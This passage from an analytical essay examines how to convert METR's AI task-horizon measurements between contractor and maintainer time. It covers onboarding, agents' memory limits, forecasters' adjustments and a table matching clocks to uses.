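People have argued about the conversion since METR's paper came out. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* says that many readers wrongly took the paper to mean that AI could replace most workers within five years. A simple correction is to shorten the horizon tenfold for missing context and another fivefold to get from 50% to 80% reliability. Making up the combined factor of 50 would take 5.6 doublings, which is more than three years at one doubling every seven months, or 20 months at the current pace.

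The tenfold part of this correction is hard to defend for month-long work. METR's ratios are high because the maintainers applied months of knowledge to fixes that took them minutes. Suppose an engineer who knows a compiler well can add a new kind of optimization to it in a month. An equally good programmer new to the compiler might need two months, or perhaps six if the area is difficult, but probably not a year. A factor of two to six means 1 to 2.6 extra doublings, or about 4 to 9 months at the current pace. These factors are guesses, but they seem more plausible than a constant multiple of 12 or a fixed 80 minutes.

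The gap may not shrink steadily, however. Tasks below some length might be too short for a newcomer to learn anything that speeds up the rest of the work, so the ratio would stay roughly constant up to that length and then fall. The SWE-bench comparison suggests that the fall starts within a few hours, but METR's issues came from its own internal code, which outsiders may take longer to learn.

A smaller gap on month-long projects also wouldn't make today's agents more valuable to insiders on short jobs, where there is little time to save.

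### What a one-month horizon would include

Kwa and colleagues chose one month as their forecasting target partly because, they argue, new hires take roughly a month to finish onboarding and start producing economic value. An AI with a one-month horizon might then be able to acquire context as a new employee does, and therefore do both high-context and low-context tasks. On this view, the contractor's clock is right for month-long work, because the agent would learn the project during the task, just as the contractor does.

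The argument depends on how long onboarding takes. Kwa and colleagues cite a source that estimates a few weeks to more than a year, with employees often becoming useful about halfway through. If learning a job took six months, a one-month horizon would be too short to include it.

The kind of task also matters, because a programmer could spend a month on a precisely specified program without learning anything about an employer. An agent that can write that program hasn't shown that it can find out which colleague to ask, or notice that the company's priorities have changed. METR (2026) points out that most months-long human projects require collaboration, which its tasks don't. It asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace a person on a three-year project with the same level of feedback from a manager, or do the person's job completely independently. METR says there's no right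 answer, because its suite has no tasks that involve back-and-forth with a human.

Albanie is more optimistic. METR's trend comes from low-context tasks, but he thinks many valuable long tasks are high-context, where onboarding helps people most. He expects agents' horizons to rise sharply once they get the same material as staff, then grow more smoothly. Agents could even learn more than a person would. Albanie admits he uses unsuitable programming libraries because he doesn't want to learn better ones, whereas a model could study the hundred most relevant repositories before choosing.

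Albanie assumes that context makes people ten times faster. If it helped agents as much, their horizons on high-context tasks would grow by 3.3 doublings, a year's progress at the current rate. Gains in experiments so far have been much smaller. Chen and colleagues got a rise from 35% to 40% by using records of related work, which, with a β of 0.8, lengthens the horizon by about 30%, or less than half a doubling. Horizons have grown faster since Albanie made his prediction, but that doesn't confirm his reasoning, because METR measured the growth on tasks that need little context.

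Agents may also be worse than people at retaining what they learn. A contractor who needs 85 minutes for her first fix, which would take a maintainer five, might have spent 80 of them learning the project. If she remembers everything and later fixes require no new learning, her average over ten similar fixes is 13 minutes, only 2.6 times the maintainer's. An agent that starts each task with no record of earlier ones has to learn the project again every time.

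Long projects also produce new context, such as which approaches have already failed and why someone made an odd choice in the second week. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tested how agents' performance declines over long runs of decisions in a controlled environment. Cutting down an agent's history made performance worse, even though earlier research suggested that models do worse with longer inputs. The paper attributes the decline to the number of steps. If month-long software projects are similar, agents will need to keep a long history and still avoid the mistakes that build up over many steps. The month a newcomer takes might then underestimate how hard the project is for an agent.

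### How forecasters allow for the gap

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, relies heavily on METR's data. Witkin quotes the group calling METR's benchmark "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Its forecasts distinguish success on the benchmark from success in a real job, and the 2025 forecast allowed for the difference in two ways. One method extended the horizon trend to a required length, which could be set long enough to compensate for the benchmark's simplicity. The other estimated when AI would match top human scores on RE-Bench, then added time for what that benchmark leaves out, including work in large codebases and work without automatic feedback.

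Raising the required horizon delays the forecast date as much as shortening the measured horizon by the same factor. Requiring 2,004 contractor hours instead of 167 delays the date by log₂ 12 doublings, and so does dividing the measured horizon by a k of 12. A forecaster who sets a long requirement because real projects need context, and also divides the measured horizon by 12, counts the same gap twice.

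The choice of clock matters less to these forecasts than whether growth keeps speeding up. METR (2026) reports that the AI Futures model is very sensitive to a setting for how much easier or harder each doubling is than the last. Changing it can move the arrival of the first "Automated Coder", an AI able to take over an AI company's programming, from 2028 to 2050. A k of 12 delays a milestone by only one or two years, and by less if growth accelerates. For example, starting from a 40-hour horizon, if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, a k of 12 means AI reaches a one-month horizon 9 months later instead of 13.

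The group updated its timelines again after METR's investigation of Anthropic. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi agrees that the timelines should be shorter. But he is less confident than AI Futures that an AI able to fully automate AI research will exist in 2027, and puts the chance below 50%, but not by much. He warns that small changes in how fast progress accelerates can move the date a lot.

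In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam says he believes the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening, so adding a constant delay wouldn't satisfy him. OpenAI's records imply a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours in October, doubling roughly every five months. At that pace, reaching 167 hours would take 6.2 doublings, or about 31 months. If the horizon on real work doubled every 3.6 months, as it does on the benchmark, it would take about 22 months. The nine-month difference comes entirely from the growth rate, which for OpenAI is only a rough estimate.

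Simple extensions of METR's trend usually don't account for context. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of how coding agents affect the software business, extends it to a workday of 8 hours, a week of 40, a month of 167 and a year of 2,000. Its uncertainty bands reflect differences between models, but not uncertainty about METR's tasks or about whose time they measure. If k were 12 throughout, its date for a one-year horizon would be the date for an insider's one-month horizon. The paper cautions that its dates aren't forecasts of when agents will replace products.

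### Which clock suits which use

Some uses of a horizon need only one clock, but someone deciding whether to give a maintainer's work to an agent needs both.

| Use of the horizon | Suitable clock | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing a freelancer | The contractor's | A freelancer would have to learn the project too |
| Replacing a maintainer | The maintainer's for the time saved, the contractor's for a first guess at the success rate | The maintainer can do the work quickly, which doesn't make it easy for the agent |
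| Tracking the trend | Either, if it is the same for all models and task lengths | A constant factor leaves the doubling time unchanged |
| Forecasting month-long work | The insider's, plus a separate estimate of learning time | Ratios from five-minute fixes probably don't apply to projects that take months |
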